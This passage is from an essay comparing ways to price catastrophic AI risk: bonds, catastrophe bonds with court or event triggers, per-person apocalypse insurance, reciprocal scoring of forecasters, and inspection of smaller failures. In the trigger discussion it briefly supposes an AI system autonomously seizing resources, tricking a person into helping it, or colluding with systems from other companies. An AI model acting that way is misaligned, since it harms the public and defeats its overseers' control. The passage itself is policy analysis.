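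The bond is also expensive. Commenters doubted that Bob could pay both Alice's victims and Carol, so they proposed locking the money away in advance. A possible loss of $1 billion would require a $2 billion bond. If locked capital earns 2 percent a year less than it could elsewhere, holding the bond for a year costs $40 million, while the fair premium for a one-in-a-million risk is $1,000. The laboratory's bill would then depend almost entirely on the cost of capital, not on the danger.

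The market yields a risk estimate that a regulator could subtract from a budget when insurers can deposit enough to cover the full loss and the probability is perhaps 1 percent or more. It might also draw out private knowledge, which ordinary insurance does poorly. An engineer who knew about a faulty filter could buy claims and push up the price, but would then gain from leaving the filter unrepaired.

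The author most wanted a market for risks that could kill everyone, but admits that the scheme does not provide one. The post also suggests creating eleven votes on each AI training run and requiring the developer to buy at least six in favor. This would make unpopular projects more expensive, but it would not reward the voters who turned out to be right.

### Bonds that pay out after an AI disaster

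Catastrophe bonds solve part of the payment problem because investors put up the money before any disaster happens. In AI Frontiers, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose a version where an AI developer sets up a separate legal entity to issue the bond. The entity keeps the investors' money in safe assets until it either has to pay for a disaster or returns the money. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium.

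The contract must define the trigger, the event that releases the money. Reti and Weil consider three kinds. A court award of damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system autonomously gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment but may be a poor sign of actual catastrophe. A trigger based on total AI-related losses across the industry avoids arguments about which company was at fault, but it spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over all of them. They think the best early design may combine these, for example by moving the money into escrow after a technical failure and releasing it when a court confirms liability.

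Investors and an independent index would set the price together. The coupon has a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on a Catastrophic Risk Index, a standardized rating of each developer's safety practices. Developers would have to publish risk data and accept outside audits. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top for bearing such a poorly understood risk:

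2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, this rate would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think regulation and growing confidence could raise that cover to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

Reti and Weil assume the 2 percent, and a real coupon would not reveal investors' own estimate very precisely. Past catastrophe bonds have paid extra returns of roughly two to five times the expected loss. A 12 percent coupon therefore implies an expected loss of 4 percent if investors want an extra return of twice the expected loss, but only about 1.7 percent if they want six times. Investors may also ask for more because an AI disaster would probably lower the value of their technology shares at the same time. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, Reti and Weil would take that as a warning that the danger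 is greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

A regulator could count such a figure against a budget for disasters costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The figure would rank developers accurately only if the index did, because the differences between their coupons come from the index. The auditors therefore matter more than the investors. The reward for a better rating is also small. On $100 million of cover, a developer that lowered its coupon from 14 to 10 percent would save $4 million a year, and Reti and Weil say the leading laboratories already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance.

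Readers of the article focused on the triggers. One asked how a contract would treat an AI system that tricks a person into helping it, or several systems from different companies working together. Another objected that after the disasters people worry about most, "there will be no courts, no measurement, no industry". Reti and Weil claim that the bonds would also make extinction less likely, which could be true if the same precautions protect against both large disasters and extinction. But the coupon includes nothing for the risk of extinction, because investors would not be alive to bear the loss on their bonds.

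### Paying people in advance

In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Nate Soares argues that AI developers who put everyone's lives at risk should pay each person for permission before any disaster happens. He regards imposing a risk without being able to cover the loss as an indirect form of theft. The premium would depend on the developer's behavior, and a reckless developer could not afford it.

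Making payments due whatever happens removes the problem of collecting after extinction, but several commenters asked who would set the premium. Ordinary insurers compete on price and lose money when they get it wrong, and these payments provide no such correction. One commenter feared that a lawmaker would decide how dangerous an activity was and could use that discretion against activities a free society should allow. Another pointed out that if everyone had to agree to the payment, a single rich person who refused any price could stop a project.

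One commenter roughly calculated what AI companies would owe for the risk of an AI apocalypse, using skilled forecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance before 2100. If the world is worth twenty years of its economic output, or around $2 quadrillion, and the companies pay in 77 yearly installments, they would owe about $100 billion a year. That valuation leaves out the value of human life. If the world is valued at $80 quadrillion instead, they would owe about $4 trillion a year. The probability and the value of the world are both disputed, and neither figure is based on the developers' own knowledge.

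The same commenter found a loophole in letting developers pay with part of the wealth their technology would create. A company could more than cover any premium by announcing that it would keep 9 percent of the universe instead of 10. To the commenter, this felt like "moving some numbers around on an extremely hypothetical ledger" while the danger stayed the same. Without the loophole, the premium might block a project with a small chance of disaster and a very large chance of enormous benefits.

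Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified and said he had meant to make a point of principle. In economic terms, apocalypse insurance is a fixed charge per unit of risk, paid to the people in danger. It applies to disasters of any size, but calculating the payment requires a probability estimate, which the scheme cannot provide. Developers would still gain from reporting a low probability, and the people receiving the money would gain from a high one.

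### Scoring forecasters against each other

Independent forecasters might supply that probability if someone could reward them for accuracy without waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes one method. An organizer recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two separate groups, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The organizer can settle the payments within days, so the method works even for forecasts of human extinction.

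Such a rule rewards agreement even when the shared answer is wrong. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if one of them always does careful work, the others know it, and careful work leads everyone to the same answer, they can win only by all saying 500 million.

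Their formal model also assumes that forecasters care about the truth for its own sake. A forecaster who chooses the figure *f* loses

α(*f* − θ)² + π(*f* − *f̄*)² + the cost of the effort,

where θ is the truth, *f̄* is the average forecast, and α and π are the weights on truth and on the prize. The best choice is an average of the forecaster's own estimate and what they expect others to say, with those weights. If a forecaster believes that the risk is 10 units, expects an average forecast of 4 and weights the two equally, they report 7. If they care only about the prize, they report 4. Honest reporting therefore depends on each forecaster expecting the others to see roughly the same truth.

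Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that they could check within a month, including ones about COVID-19, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. The second competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The third entered a lottery that ignored accuracy. The table gives the median standardized error, where lower is better.

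| Basis of the prize | Main measure | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the main measure, the first two groups did not differ significantly, and both beat the lottery group. On the second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than scoring on outcomes. The study is a preprint and had not been peer reviewed.

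Lehmann points out that the experiment did not quite test the method as designed. The participants predicted the estimates of an expert panel, whose members were competing to predict actual outcomes, rather than those of an equal group. Participants who thought the panel knew more than they did had a stronger reason to look for the truth than two ordinary groups predicting each other would have. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their medians were fairly similar, but nobody could check the estimates directly, so Lehmann treats the study as a demonstration.

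Lehmann also reviews contrary evidence. Gao and colleagues (2014) had people play a repeated game with a related scoring rule, under which matching false reports paid more than the truth. The players soon learned to coordinate on false reports, and a group that received a fixed payment was more truthful. But Atanasov and colleagues (2025) found that scoring people against a combined forecast improved their accuracy on low-probability events about as much as scoring them on outcomes did. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too limited to recommend any of these methods for policy or business.

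The best-tested approach is to tell people that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining the formula. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, people said they would donate 77 percent of their earnings to charity, but those who had to give donated only 44 percent. People who were told that honesty would earn them the most said they would donate 47 percent. A laboratory with $80 million at stake, however, would probably have someone check the formula rather than rely on that assurance.

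*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) extends the idea to a market that may end at random after any forecast and pays nearly all forecasters according to the final one. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and so should know the most. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for risks to human survival, where accuracy scores come too late to inform decisions.

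Reciprocal scoring can produce a risk estimate for a disaster of any size, which none of the insurance schemes can do. But if the scoring uses squared errors, the reward for accuracy is negligible when probabilities are tiny, because the squared difference between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹² is only about 10⁻¹⁸. The organizer would have to measure errors in orders of magnitude instead, so that someone whose answer is a thousand times too low loses a noticeable sum.

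A greater weakness for risk contracts is that the risk estimate comes from outsiders. Karger and colleagues admit that a forecaster with private information should ignore it if the other group is unlikely to have it. They answer that large teams discover most things. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a useful article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent. But outsiders may have no chance of finding a laboratory's secret test results. Two teams of the laboratory's own engineers would know the results, but they could easily agree on a low figure that suited their employer.

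### Checking smaller failures

A regulator can learn more of what a laboratory knows about its risk by asking it to predict events that happen often enough to check without waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose a laboratory claims a risk of 10⁻⁹ because three separate barriers would all have to fail at once, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. Inspectors who watch 10,000 uses of each barrier should see about ten failures per barrier. If they see a hundred per barrier, each fails about once in 100 uses, and the risk is about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the laboratory's figure.

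Inspectors do not need to check every prediction. Lehmann notes that scoring rules that reward honesty still do so when a forecast has only some chance of being checked against the truth. A regulator could check one prediction in twenty, chosen at random, and make the penalty twenty times as large. It could also stop the project when the predictions fail, which works even if the laboratory cannot afford the penalty.

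This method gives a usable charge for disasters of any size, including extinction, provided that they can happen only through a chain of smaller, observable failures. It can't detect a common cause that would disable all three barriers at once. The inspectors also have to see the failures themselves, because if the regulator relied on laboratories' own records, a laboratory that recorded every fault would look more dangerous than one that didn't.
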